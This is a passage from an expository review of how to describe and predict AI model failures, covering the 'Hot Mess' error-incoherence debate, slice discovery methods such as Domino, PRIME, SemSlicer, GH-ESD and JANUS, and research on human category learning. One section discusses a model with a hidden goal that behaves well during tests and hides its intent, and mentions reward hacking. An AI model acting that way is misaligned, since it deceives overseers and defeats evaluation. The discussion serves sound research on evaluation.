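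Other results point towards regularity. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed 22 models that had each attempted 108 office and software tasks three times. In 22.5 per cent of model-task pairs, the model succeeded on some runs and failed on others, and in 65 per cent it failed every time. About 85 per cent of all failed runs therefore came from pairs in which the model never succeeded, although more attempts would probably have produced a few successes.

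Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two independent wrong answers were more likely to match when the mode was on. This seems to contradict *The Hot Mess of AI*, in which Hägele and colleagues found more variation in attempts that happened to run long. But that is a different comparison, and when they deliberately gave most models more room to reason, they too found slightly less variation. Althoubi also counts only how often wrong answers match, which avoids confusing rare errors with varied ones.

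### The inference to future risk

Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI may resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a goal that nobody trained the system to have. They would therefore give relatively more attention to reward hacking and badly chosen training goals, since a model can pursue those consistently.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects to both the measure and this inference. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, however large or small the total error is. A model with tiny variance and even smaller bias would score close to 1 although it almost never failed, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would score 0. Neither score shows whether the model could carry out a harmful plan. A commenter adds that variation can be deliberate. In some games the best strategy is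 to randomise, so a perfect player would look incoherent.

The researchers accepted some of this. One of them suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name and agreed that parts of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. The paper now uses "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence", and the revised blog post describes the relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. The researchers still maintain that the finding about length is robust, and argue that measured trends are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments.

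The study's critics and defenders disagree most about deception. RobertM argues that a model with a hidden goal could behave well during tests and show only its ordinary, scattered mistakes. One of the researchers replies that such a model would consistently bring about an unwanted outcome, which the measure would count as bias. But the measure would do so only if the tests included situations in which the model acts on its goal. David Johnston, who defends the study in the comments, makes a more modest argument. If models became highly competent before they acquired the right goals, their failures should be consistent, so varied failures are some evidence against models developing in that order. He calls this evidence extremely weak, which seems right because the experiments mostly used exam questions and software repairs.

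### Scattered errors on predictable tasks

Error-incoherence is measured across repeated attempts at one task, but a failure report generalises over many tasks. For example, a model could answer unpredictably whenever a question involves more than ten steps and reliably otherwise. Its errors on any one long question would vary between attempts, but "involves more than ten steps" would still be a good rule for which questions produce errors.

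*MortarBench* (2026) tests AI agents that process mortgage applications, and pairs each question with two sets of loan documents. Depending on the model, an error on the second set was 3 to 10.7 times as likely when the model had got the first set wrong as when it had got it right. For GPT-5.5, it was 6.8 times as likely. *MortarBench* concludes that most of the errors come from consistent false beliefs rather than chance.

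But chance can produce similar ratios if some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model always answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and has an even chance of failing each of the other 20. On the first set of documents, it gets 10 questions wrong. On the second set, it will fail about 5 of those 10 again (50 per cent) and about 5 of the 90 it first got right (5.6 per cent). The ratio is 9, even though chance decided the outcome of every hard question. A report could still be useful if the 20 hard questions had something in common that people could recognise.

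Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found such features in school mathematics. They created about 100,000 versions of each word problem by changing the names and numbers. In a problem about a juggler, about 82 per cent of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In one case the model calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. When Kim and colleagues took the majority answer from more attempts, the failures became more concentrated, because voting removes scattered errors and leaves the ones a model makes most of the time.

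The rule "the problem contains 2/7" has high coverage but could have low precision. If a model failed one problem in 1,000, and one problem in 20 contained 2/7, a rule with 82 per cent coverage would have a precision of only about 1.6 per cent. The model would fail about 16 times as often as usual on the problems with 2/7, but it would still answer nearly all of those problems correctly.

Even consistent errors can be hard to describe. The image classifiers that Ilyas and colleagues studied repeat their mistakes reliably, but people can't see the features responsible. A model can also make a different consistent mistake on each task, just as reward hacks take many forms. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) examines wrong answers to ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another. The programs that reproduced models'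 wrong answers tended to be shorter than those for correct answers. Each error may therefore follow a simple rule, but if every puzzle needs a separate rule, a report can't describe the errors in general terms.

Some of the variation may also have identifiable causes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that a model may lose track of an instruction it read long before, fail to look for information it needs, or weigh its values wrongly. The post proposes repeating the instruction just before the decision, to see which failures disappear, then giving the model a way to ask for information, but it reports no results. If repeating the instruction did remove many failures, "forgets early instructions during long tasks" would be a reasonable description of them, even though nobody could predict which attempts would fail.

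### Rates instead of forecasts

Randomness limits the precision of a description but not its coverage. If a model fails 30 per cent of its attempts at long tasks, and nothing about the tasks shows which attempts will fail, then "long tasks" has a precision of 0.30, though it may cover nearly all the failures. The error ratio is then about 0.43, slightly below the 0.5 at which Stringham and colleagues consider a pattern worth teaching. A report can still give the failure rate and the conditions that raise it. Insurers likewise state how much more often young drivers crash without knowing which drivers will crash this year.

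Some of these conditions appear only once an attempt is under way. For each task, Lee identified the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used. After a call to a tool outside this set, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too. When the same model both succeeded and failed at a task, its successful runs kept closer to the set, but the difference became clear only about three quarters of the way through. Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs that had strayed furthest by that point would raise their success rate by 8.8 percentage points. He regards straying as a cause of failure, but it could also be a symptom, since an agent already in difficulty may try unusual tools. In either case, a person watching the run could use it as a warning sign.

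Readers who know that errors are scattered can also repeat the task. If a model errs independently on 10 per cent of attempts at a question, at least two of three attempts will be wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. Repetition does not help with consistent errors, and agreement between attempts may make a wrong answer look reliable. In the tests by Tan and colleagues, a method based on disagreement between answers detected self-consistent errors about as well as guessing, or worse. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports a similar problem among 38 models that took an economics exam five times. A misleading detail in the question made their answers less accurate but just as stable.

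A failure rate alone does not show whether failures follow a pattern. An agent that fails every refund request can have the same failure rate as one that fails at random, but only the first needs a rule about refunds. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore recommends that testers report recurring failures as well as the frequency and severity of errors.

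## Whether descriptions of known failures predict new ones

Testers can report only failures that have already happened, but readers mostly want to know about future ones. A description may fit every failure its writer saw and still be false of the model, because the writer saw a small and often unusual sample. The four views disagree about how often this should happen. If most failures follow rules that people can state, a careful description of known failures should usually hold for new cases. If failures form loose families or scatter at random, people will still see patterns in any twenty of them, but much of what they describe won't hold for new cases. Researchers have tested this most directly with image models, because they can check a description by collecting more photographs that match it.

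### How slice discovery works

A slice is a subset of data on which someone measures a model's accuracy. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a slice that would be dangerous to overlook. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, and models trained to find collapsed lungs in X-rays learned to look for the drain, so they tended to miss patients who had not yet been treated. A hospital may not be able to look up a model's accuracy on patients without a drain, because medical records may not state whether an X-ray shows one.

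Slice discovery algorithms search for such groups without a list of features to try. Domino works in three steps:

1. It uses a model such as CLIP to convert pictures and phrases into embeddings, so that a photograph of a dog lies near the word "dog".
2. It groups pictures that lie close together and on which the classifier made the same kind of mistake.
3. It averages the embeddings in each group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. From thousands of candidate phrases, it then picks the one whose embedding best matches what remains.

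The second step sets slice discovery apart from ordinary clustering. Leaving aside a factor for the size of each slice, Domino scores how well a picture fits a slice as follows:

Fit = P(embedding | slice) × P(true label | slice)^γ × P(classifier's answer | slice)^γ

If γ is zero, pictures are grouped only by appearance. As γ grows, the grouping depends more on whether pictures share a true label and the same answer from the classifier. One slice might then contain dogs that the classifier called cats, while similar dogs that it recognised go into other slices.

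Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, each with a known group on which the model did badly, such as one that was rare or often mislabelled in the training data. Domino found 36 per cent of these groups. With ordinary photographs, the first phrase it suggested was the group's name or a synonym in 35 to 41 per cent of settings, depending on the kind of group. Because every setting contained at least one real weakness that had a name, the test could not show how often a reader would see a convincing slice and describe a weakness that the model did not have.

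### Readers' descriptions checked on more photographs

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) ran that test with 15 computer science students who knew some machine learning. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs, chose five kinds of object (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), and ran Domino and a second algorithm, PlaneSpot, on the photographs of each. They took 20 slices from each algorithm and, for comparison, made 20 more by picking the model's errors at random.

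Each student saw 12 slices, with three students per slice. For every slice, a student looked at 20 photographs with the model's errors outlined in red, described the group the model seemed to do badly on, and marked the photographs that belonged to it. The students did not know which method had produced each slice. They wrote 180 descriptions, one of which was that the model misses broccoli on pizza.

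The researchers then used CLIP to search for photographs of the object that matched each description, and checked the matches by hand. They found at least 15 matches for 136 of the descriptions, and set the other 44 aside. For the rest, they compared the model's accuracy on the matching photographs with its accuracy on the object in general:

Performance gap = accuracy on all photographs of the object − accuracy on those that match

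A description counted as correct if the gap was at least 20 percentage points. Of the 136 descriptions, 70 (51 per cent) were correct.

| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions | Photographs that matched the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino did significantly better than random errors. PlaneSpot's slices were as easy to describe as Domino's, and the descriptions fitted equally well, but only about half of PlaneSpot's descriptions were correct. Across both algorithms, the number of photographs that matched a description had a correlation of 0.08 with the performance gap and 0.06 with whether the description was correct, neither reliably different from zero. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all descriptions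 of these slices.

The students also often described the same slice differently. Of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, all three students gave equivalent descriptions for 25 per cent and three different descriptions for 30 per cent. A report based on one person's reading of a slice therefore depends partly on who that person was. Slices they disagreed on may still follow a rule, since a model could be bad at both broccoli on pizza and broccoli under cheese.

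The threshold makes the results look somewhat worse than they are, because a description would count as incorrect if accuracy were only 15 points lower on the photographs that matched it, even though it might still be worth knowing. The three methods ranked the same at other thresholds. But the researchers drew the matching photographs from the same collection as the slices, so a few of the errors that had prompted a description may also have counted in its favour. The study was also small and tested only one model. It is still good evidence that people can describe a set of failures well without learning where the model fails.

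### A good fit to a bad sample

Suppose a collection contains 200 photographs taken in snow, and a model gets 85 per cent of them right, the same as in other weather, so it makes 30 errors in snow. A slice discovery algorithm groups similar errors, and it shows a reader 20 snowy photographs, 14 of which the model got wrong.

| Photographs in snow | Errors | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown to the reader | 14 | 6 | 30% |
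| Not shown | 16 | 164 | 91% |
| All | 30 | 170 | 85% |

The reader writes, "The model fails in snow." All 20 photographs show snow, but the description is false. The reader has seen that every photograph in a group with many errors is snowy, which is little evidence of how many snowy photographs are errors. The description appears to have a precision of 0.70, but its precision over all snowy photographs is 0.15, the same as the error rate for photographs picked at random. A company that believed the report might keep a driving system out of snowy regions, even though it works as well there as anywhere else.

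Johnson and colleagues suggest that their students made mistakes because slice discovery algorithms look for groups with many errors, and so tend to pick an unrepresentative sample from any group a person would recognise. The researchers did not test this explanation separately, but it would account for the near-zero correlations. If every slice has a higher error rate than its group as a whole, a reader can't tell from the slices which groups the model handles poorly.

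The 14 errors might also have something narrower in common, such as snow on the camera lens. The reader could discover this by comparing them with snowy photographs that the model got right, but the algorithm leaves out most of those. After the study, several students said they would have liked to see more photographs, and one wanted to retrieve others to check how good a description was.

### Descriptions before errors

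An obvious remedy is to choose the description first and then count the errors among all the cases that match it. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023), in *PRIME*, do this with tags. A separate model labels every photograph with words such as "grass", "black" or "hanging", and PRIME then measures the classifier's accuracy for each combination of up to four tags. It reports a combination if it meets three conditions:

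- Enough photographs have all the tags, for example at least 30.
- Accuracy on them is well below the average for the class, for example by 30 percentage points.
- Every tag is needed, so that removing any one of them gives a group on which the classifier does clearly better.

In the snow example, PRIME would count all 200 photographs tagged "snow", find an accuracy of 85 per cent, and report nothing. When it does report a combination of tags, accuracy tends to be low on new photographs with those tags too. One classifier recognised apes 86 per cent of the time, but only 42 per cent if the ape was hanging, the photograph contained a branch, and something in it was black. On photographs that PRIME had not used, accuracy was 69 to 73 per cent with any one of these tags, 55 to 56 per cent with any two, and 41 per cent with all three. Across four collections of images, combinations of three tags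 lowered accuracy on new photographs by an average of 23 to 35 percentage points.

Rezaei and colleagues also explain why clusters are hard to describe. They took photographs of faces that people had labelled with 40 attributes, and measured how far apart CLIP placed them. Two photographs that shared at least five attributes were farther apart than a random pair 34 per cent of the time. An algorithm that relies on these distances will therefore separate some photographs that a person would group together, and group others that have little in common.

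The trade-off is that PRIME misses some failures, because it can't report anything the tagging model has no word for. Its tags can also be ambiguous, since "white" may refer to the animal or to the wall behind it. Rezaei and colleagues focused more on how well the descriptions held up than on how many of the failures they covered. PRIME would also summarise a family-resemblance category poorly, because it would report many separate combinations of tags instead of the single criterion that covers them, which is having at least m of n tags.

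### Gathering every case that matches

Tags and keywords are too crude for many descriptions of text. If someone suspects that a filter for toxic comments wrongly flags harmless comments about Muslims, a search for "Muslim" or "Islam" will miss comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) use a language model to find the relevant texts, a method they call semantic slicing. Their system, SemSlicer, turns a description into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text is related to Muslims, and has the language model answer it for every text in a collection. The user can then measure the filter's accuracy on the texts for which the answer was yes.

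Yang and colleagues compared SemSlicer's choices with existing labels for 26 groups of texts. SemSlicer's average F1 score was 0.76 when a person helped word the questions and the prompt included a few worked examples, and 0.63 when it used only a standard question. Keyword searches could do much worse. A search for the word "location" found about 6 per cent of the hotel reviews that discussed location.

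According to the existing labels, models did significantly worse on 7 of the 26 groups. SemSlicer's slices identified all 7 and wrongly flagged one other. Yang and colleagues estimate that sorting 6,000 comments by one description costs between $0.26 and $9.56, compared with $432 for paid workers. At that price, someone writing a failure report could check every description in it.

SemSlicer has to be given descriptions, and its results depend on how a language model interprets them. It did well on "Muslim" but poorly on comments that referred to men, for which its F1 score never exceeded 0.33. A description such as "too agreeable" would probably be harder to apply, because people disagree about which cases match. The measured accuracy would then apply to the language model's interpretation of the phrase, which may differ from what the description's author meant.

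### Testing whether errors rise with the match

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, combined the writing and the testing of descriptions. They studied models that find objects in photographs. One language model lists situations that should make the task hard, and further descriptions come from captions of parts of the photographs. A vision–language model, which can answer questions about pictures, then judges how well each object fits each description. Its score comes from the strength z that it gives to the answers "yes" and "no":

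Match score = e^z(yes) ÷ (e^z(yes) + e^z(no))

Each object gets a score from 0 to 1 for how well it fits a description. The system keeps a description only if errors become more common as the score rises. It kept "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" but rejected one about very distant cars because errors showed no steady trend as the score rose. It had too few examples to decide on one about cars largely hidden by trees.

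To test GH-ESD, Zhang and colleagues had three experts define 21 kinds of detection failure, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person, and had annotators mark every instance. Of the ten objects that best matched each kind of failure, GH-ESD got an average of 7.3 right, while the best rival, which combines tags, got 6.3. A language model judged that 74 per cent of GH-ESD's 102 sentences were related to one of the experts' failures, and that together they covered 90 per cent of those failures. For the rival's 3,666 combinations of tags, the figures were 36 and 71 per cent. Sentences can include what is hiding a bicycle, while a tag can record only that it is partly hidden.

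This is some of the best evidence that short descriptions can capture real failures, but the design of the test favoured them. The researchers removed every error outside the experts' categories by replacing the model's answer with the right one. Every remaining error therefore had a description, so the result does not show what share of a model's errors people can describe. Zhang and colleagues got a more realistic result when they used the description of partly hidden bicycles to repair the model. They found similar photographs in a separate training collection and gave them more weight in further training. The model's average precision on bicycles, a standard detection score, rose to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary further training.

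Most of the useful descriptions came from what the language model already expected to be difficult. On their own, these identified 6.2 of the ten best matches correctly, compared with 2.1 for descriptions drawn from the photographs. In MultiMon, by contrast, language models could name few of CLIP's failures without seeing the evidence. The kind of failure may explain the difference. People also find it hard to spot a bicycle behind a pedestrian, so written sources discuss the problem, but few people would have guessed that CLIP ignores the word "not".

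### Patterns that arise by chance

Even an honest count can mislead if someone tries many descriptions and reports the worst. There are about four million ways to choose up to four tags from a list of 100, and a model will do badly on some of them by luck. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, study this problem in language models with a procedure called JANUS. It starts from a fixed list of yes-or-no properties of the questions, such as whether a question is long, and computes a difference for each:

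Lift = error rate on questions with the property − error rate on the others

To find out how large a lift can arise by chance, JANUS creates decoys. It takes a property and reassigns its yes and no labels to questions at random, which breaks any link with the errors. It then estimates what share of the selected properties are probably flukes:

Estimated share of flukes = (number of properties × share of decoys that pass) ÷ number of properties that pass

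Suppose 6 of 10 real properties and 4 of 200 decoys have a lift above some threshold. Since 2 per cent of the decoys pass, about 0.2 of the 10 real properties should pass by chance, so the estimated share of chance results among the 6 that passed is 0.2/6, or about 3 per cent. JANUS selects properties at a threshold where this estimate is at most 10 per cent. It then checks each one on questions set aside at the start, and confirms it only if the lift has the same direction and is still at least 10 percentage points.

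Repantis and colleagues first tried this on 160 questions of their own design, which required Claude Haiku 4.5 to find a code in a set of linked tables. The model failed 65 per cent of the questions that took three lookups to get from a project to its code, and 7.5 per cent of those that took one. JANUS confirmed this pattern, along with four closely related ones and a property that was associated with fewer errors. In several of the failures, the model returned a code from an earlier table instead of completing the lookups. A reader could easily use a report of this pattern.

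JANUS did not confirm any patterns on samples from two public benchmarks, although an algorithm that searches for groups with many errors found some, including one with an error rate of 93 per cent. In a separate analysis of one benchmark, 20 of 34 properties were associated with an error rate at least 10 points higher or lower on the questions used for selection. Only one of the 20 stood out from the decoys, with an error rate 36 points lower, and the difference shrank to 5 points on questions set aside from the same benchmark. A report based only on the selection questions would therefore have overstated the pattern.

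Despite these results, the model's errors on the benchmarks may still follow a pattern, because a small test set can leave a true description unconfirmed. The samples had only 150 and 115 questions, and in simulations of that size JANUS confirmed a real difference of 15 points less than 10 per cent of the time. To be confirmed in 80 per cent of simulations, the difference had to be about 37 points for one sample and 47 for the other. A standard statistical correction for testing many properties selected the same patterns in the real data and gave fewer false alarms than JANUS. Checking descriptions on separate questions is therefore more important than using decoys.

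### Whether writers prefer simple rules

A description may also go wrong because its writer prefers a certain kind of rule. In *Family Resemblance, Conceptual Cohesiveness, and Category Construction* (1987), Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson asked people to sort items into two groups. The items formed two families, each with a prototype and several members that differed from it in one feature. Most people sorted by a single feature rather than by overall resemblance. They were more likely to sort by family when they could see how the features were connected.

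This habit could make it hard to notice that failures are only loosely related, because a simple rule seems to work. Suppose five failures and five successes vary in four features. One failure has all four features, and each of the other four lacks a different one. One success has none of the features, and each of the other four has only one, which is different in each case.

| Description | Failures matched | Successes matched | Coverage | Precision |
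|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the first feature | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Has at least three of the four features | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A writer who reported only the first feature would have a fairly good description and little reason to look further. The failure it misses and the success it wrongly includes would look like noise. But the sorting experiments are only indirect evidence about failure reports. Nobody told the participants which items belonged together, whereas someone writing about a model's errors usually knows which cases failed. The preference probably matters more when people sort failures into types, as taxonomy developers do.

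Language models may have a similar preference. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models the tasks from 258 psychology experiments on people. In one task, people saw the numbers 15, 39 and 35, all produced by an unknown program, and judged whether the program was likely to produce 41. Eighteen per cent said yes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 answered yes in all ten of their runs, on the grounds that all the numbers were odd. Wu and colleagues think that people also considered how close 41 was to the numbers they had seen, while the models used the first compact rule that fitted.

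The comparison is striking but weak, because only 11 people judged this item, so 18 per cent means two of them, and the researchers chose it as an example of extreme disagreement. Repeated answers from one model also vary much less than answers from different people, so ten runs are not equivalent to ten people. The people may also have used a more specific rule rather than a sense of resemblance. The numbers 15, 39 and 35 are each the product of two odd primes, and 41 is not, so a person using that rule would also say no.

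The example applies most to reports that a language model writes from a list of failures alone. Three odd numbers fit "odd", "below 40" and "product of two odd primes" equally well, and only a number that the program would not produce can rule any of these out. Similarly, a list of failures can't show which of their shared features also occur in successes. Stringham and colleagues gave GPT-4o the questions that a model had got wrong and asked what they had in common. In a second prompt, they also included questions that the model had answered correctly and asked how the two groups differed. The correctly answered questions can show that a rule is too broad.

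None of these studies measured whether language models favour one-feature rules when they write about failures. The sentences in GH-ESD suggest that models can go beyond such rules, since many describe a relation between two objects, and the sentences matched the experts' categories more closely than combinations of tags did. A simple rule is also easy to test once written down. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system for improving prompts in which one agent writes hypotheses about a model's errors, with counts and case numbers, and an "investigator" then checks whether the evidence supports a given hypothesis. However, the first agent's instructions require an exact number of hypotheses, so if the errors contain fewer patterns, the agent has to invent some and the investigator has to reject them.

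## Whether being told the rule helps people sort cases

A description of a model's failures may be true of new cases and still not help the person who reads it. SemSlicer and similar tools measure how often a model fails on cases that match a description, but they don't test whether a reader could pick out those cases unaided. Psychologists have studied a simpler version of this task for decades by asking people to sort pictures into two categories. In one experiment, they told some people the best way to sort them, which helped with one kind of category and made no measurable difference with another.

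### Rule-based and information-integration categories

The pictures are usually discs with dark and light stripes that vary in width and tilt. *Multiple Systems of Perceptual Category Learning* (Ashby and Valentin, 2017) describes a typical experiment, in which a person sees one disc at a time, presses a key to assign it to category A or B, and then learns whether the answer was right. This continues for hundreds or thousands of discs.

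In a rule-based category, the best strategy is to make separate yes-or-no judgements, such as whether the stripes are narrow. An information-integration category requires people to combine width and tilt before deciding. A disc with stripes of a given width may belong to A at one tilt and to B at another, and the width that separates A from B changes gradually with the tilt. Ashby and Valentin compare this to looking for tumours in X-rays, which takes years to learn and which expert radiologists can only partly explain.

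A straight line parallel to one axis separates the simplest rule-based categories on a chart of width against tilt. Rotating these categories by 45 degrees produces information-integration categories that are just as far apart. A standard clustering program would do equally well on both, but people learn the rule-based categories much faster.

The best-known explanation is COVIS ("competition between verbal and implicit systems"), a 1998 theory that people have two ways of learning categories. With the verbal system, they think of a rule, hold it in mind while testing it, and replace it if it leads to too many mistakes. With the implicit system, they gradually come to associate similar-looking discs with a response, much as they acquire a habit, and can't say what they have learned. Both systems learn at the same time and compete to determine the answer, but people strongly favor rules at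 first. If the theory is right, a description of the best strategy should help people who can use a rule and do little for people who have to rely on habit.

### "Thick and tilted" and "more thick than tilted"

In *When instructions don't help*, Rosedahl, Serota and Ashby (2021) tested this prediction with 58 students. Some learned rule-based categories and others learned information-integration categories. Within each set, the researchers told about half the students the best strategy before they began and reminded them of it after every mistake. The rest had to work it out themselves. Each of the four groups had 13 to 16 students, and every student sorted 600 discs with feedback on each one.

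Both strategies used stripe width and tilt equally. In the table, discs with thicker stripes have a lower x, and discs with more tilted stripes have a lower y.

| | Rule-based | Information-integration |
|---|---|---|
| A disc belongs to A if | x < 75 and y < 75 | y > x |
| Instruction for choosing A | "thick and tilted" | "more thick than tilted" |
| Final accuracy, told the strategy | 82% | 80% |
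| Final accuracy, not told | 65% | 80% |
| Used the best type of strategy by the end, told | 13 of 14 | 12 of 15 |
| Used the best type of strategy by the end, not told | 3 of 13 | 14 of 16 |

The rule-based instruction worked quickly. Over the first 100 discs, 8 of the 14 students who had heard it were already using a rule with two conditions, compared with 1 of the 13 who had not. For the information-integration categories, 7 students in each group were using the best type of strategy over the same period, so the instruction doesn't seem to have helped students find it sooner.

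The instruction that failed was at least as short and accurate as the one that worked. As a formula it is arguably simpler, since it contains one comparison and no cut-off values. Rosedahl and colleagues point out that a robot able to measure thickness and tilt could easily follow it without mistakes. A person has trouble comparing the two, because the instruction doesn't specify how much thickness equals how much tilt. The instruction that worked, "thick and tilted", is also incomplete, since it omits the cut-off values, but people can learn each of those separately from feedback.

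A rule with a short formula can therefore still be hard to use. Feldman's measure of complexity applies only to formulas built from yes-or-no features, so it doesn't cover a rule like "more thick than tilted". Some descriptions of AI misbehaviour also compare two amounts. For example, Vennemeyer and colleagues' formula for excess praise fits on one line, but the reader has to compare the praise given with the praise warranted. Since both are amounts of praise, they may be easier to compare than thickness and tilt.

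### How far the result extends

Students reached 80 per cent without the second instruction, which could explain why it failed to help. But Rosedahl and colleagues argue that advice could still have sped up their learning, because fewer than half of these students were using the best type of strategy early on. The groups were also small, because the pandemic stopped the experiment at 58 people instead of the planned 104, and the spread of scores is compatible with a benefit of up to about 7 percentage points. The experiment therefore rules out a gain like the one for the rule-based categories, but not a modest one.

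The gain for the rule-based categories was large partly because people rarely find a rule with two conditions on their own. Rosedahl and colleagues cite an experiment in which people sorted 100 lines of varying length and angle into two groups however they liked, then did so four more times, using a new method each time. Almost none of the hundreds of results used a rule with two conditions. Being told a rule with one condition would probably help less, because people often find such rules without being told, sometimes even without feedback. A failure report may therefore be most useful when it combines two or three features that readers can easily check but would not think to combine.

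Rosedahl and colleagues expect instructions to be of some use in real information-integration tasks. Their example is a radiologist who looks at calcifications, small deposits of calcium, in a mammogram to decide whether a patient needs further tests. An expert considers whether the deposits look unusual or vary in shape and size, which is hard to put into words. But a beginner who recommends tests whenever there are five or more deposits in a cubic centimetre will do better than chance. Few beginners would discover that rule on their own, so teaching it should help them improve quickly, though not to an expert's level. X-rays, unlike the discs, also contain many irrelevant details, so instructions can also help people know where to look.

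A rule that works fairly well may also discourage people from looking for a better strategy. In *Supervisory control of declarative and procedural responding* (2026), Ashby reviews an experiment in which a rule with one condition gave the right answer for 90 per cent of the pictures. To get the rest right, people had to give up the rule for some pictures and rely on the implicit system. Only 2 of 53 people seemed to do so after 1,200 trials, and most kept to a simple rule. Nobody had told them that rule, and people might hold on even more firmly to one from an expert. Someone who has learned a failure report with a coverage of 0.90 could similarly stop looking for the remaining failures.

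### The dispute over two systems

Much of the evidence for COVIS consists of dissociations, in which a change to the task affects one kind of learning more than the other. Ashby and Valentin report that waiting 2.5 seconds for feedback impairs information-integration learning, while waiting 10 seconds does not affect rule-based learning. A second task that occupies memory mainly impairs rule-based learning.

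In *The Effect of Feedback Delay and Feedback Type on Perceptual Category Learning*, Dunn, Newell and Kalish (2012) argue that a dissociation is weak evidence for two systems. Suppose a single process underlies both kinds of learning, and people have nearly mastered the rule-based categories but are still improving quickly on the others. A disturbance that sets this process back equally in both cases might then lower accuracy by 1 point on the first kind and 10 on the second. To test for this, Dunn and colleagues plot accuracy on one kind of category against accuracy on the other under every condition. If the results all lie on one rising curve, a single factor is enough to explain them. An earlier experiment in which people had to swap response keys had seemed to support COVIS, but its results fit one curve.

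Dunn and colleagues also repeated the delayed-feedback test. When a varying striped disc filled the screen during the wait, the delay impaired only information-integration learning, and the points did not fit a single curve. When they showed a fixed pattern instead, the effect disappeared. COVIS attributes the harm to the passage of time, so the picture on the screen should not matter. They suggest that a second striped disc interferes with people's memory of the first. They concede that their first result is also a problem for rival theories, because two well-known models that treat both kinds of category alike failed to reproduce it.

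Other critics question how researchers decide which strategy a person used. The usual method fits a few mathematical models to someone's answers and picks the one that fits best. Donkin, Newell and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying Strategy Use in Category Learning Tasks*, had 62 students sort lines into four information-integration categories, then added new lines for which different strategies predicted different answers. They considered 14 rule strategies instead of the usual 2, and 12 information-integration strategies instead of 1. The usual method would have classed 89 per cent of the students as using an information-integration strategy, but the fuller analysis clearly supported this for only 48 per cent. Another 29 per cent were clearly using rules, and the rest could have been doing either.

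People's accounts also suggest that they use rules more often than COVIS implies. In *Memory for exemplars in category learning*, Edmunds, Wills and Milton (2016) trained students to sort grey squares by size and brightness, then asked what instructions they would give someone who had to copy their answers exactly. None of those who had learned information-integration categories recommended relying on instinct. Most described rules, often with several steps, such as sorting very small and very large squares by size and the rest by brightness. The students may have partly invented these accounts afterwards, and some accounts had gaps. For example, one student put large dark squares in B and small light ones in A, but didn't say where a small dark square should go.

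Defenders of COVIS have a good reply to the claim that information-integration categories are simply harder to learn. Ashby and Valentin argue that if one system learned both kinds, stress, lack of sleep or a second task should impair learning of the harder kind more, but they impair rule-based learning more. Pigeons also learn both kinds at the same rate, as one would expect of animals that can't reason with rules. But macaques and capuchin monkeys learn rule-based categories faster, as people do, so the advantage may not depend on language. Ashby and Valentin speculate that the advantage comes from the ability to attend to one feature and ignore the others.

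The two sides still disagree. Robert Nosofsky, a member of Donkin's team, long argued that a single system could explain the findings if people compare each new item with remembered ones and pay more attention to some features than others. Ashby and Ell, in *Single versus multiple systems of category learning*, replied that versions of this model that matched people's accuracy in one experiment failed to match other results from the same experiment. Donkin and colleagues accept that their results challenge the single-system model, since many students clearly used rules, but they add that people can use several strategies within a single system.

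In 2024, Minda and colleagues reviewed the evidence and favoured multiple systems. Edmunds, Wills and Milton (2025), in *Structure-based dissociations provide agnostic evidence to the multiple-systems debate*, answered that the usual method of identifying strategies tends to find whichever strategy suits the categories, whatever people are doing. They consider the evidence ambiguous at best without a reliable way to tell which system someone is using. *The Effect of Concurrent Auditory Working Memory Task in Auditory Category Learning* found that doing a memory task while categorising sounds lowered accuracy on both kinds of category. That could count against two systems, or it could mean only that most people used rules for both kinds, as the study's strategy analysis indicated.

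Ashby still calls the evidence for multiple systems overwhelming, but his 2026 paper rejects COVIS's account of when people switch between systems, because they switch much less often than the theory predicts. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* shows that a single artificial neural network can learn both from examples in its current input and by gradually changing its connections, and that this can produce dissociations like those in people. Two kinds of learning may therefore not require two separate systems.

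### Instructions under a single system

The main result of *When instructions don't help* does not depend on how this dispute ends. Rosedahl and colleagues measured accuracy directly, and found that one accurate sentence of instruction raised it while another did not. Their counts of strategies are less certain, because they compared only a few kinds of rule with one information-integration strategy, and Donkin and colleagues showed that such comparisons can be misleading. Some of the 26 students classed as using the best information-integration strategy by the end may have been using more complicated rules.

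Under COVIS, no wording would help much with information-integration categories, because the implicit system can't use verbal instructions. But if there is only one system, and people learn these categories with complicated rules, "more thick than tilted" may have failed because it isn't the kind of rule they can apply. A writer could then try to break the comparison into separate judgements, as the students with the grey squares did.

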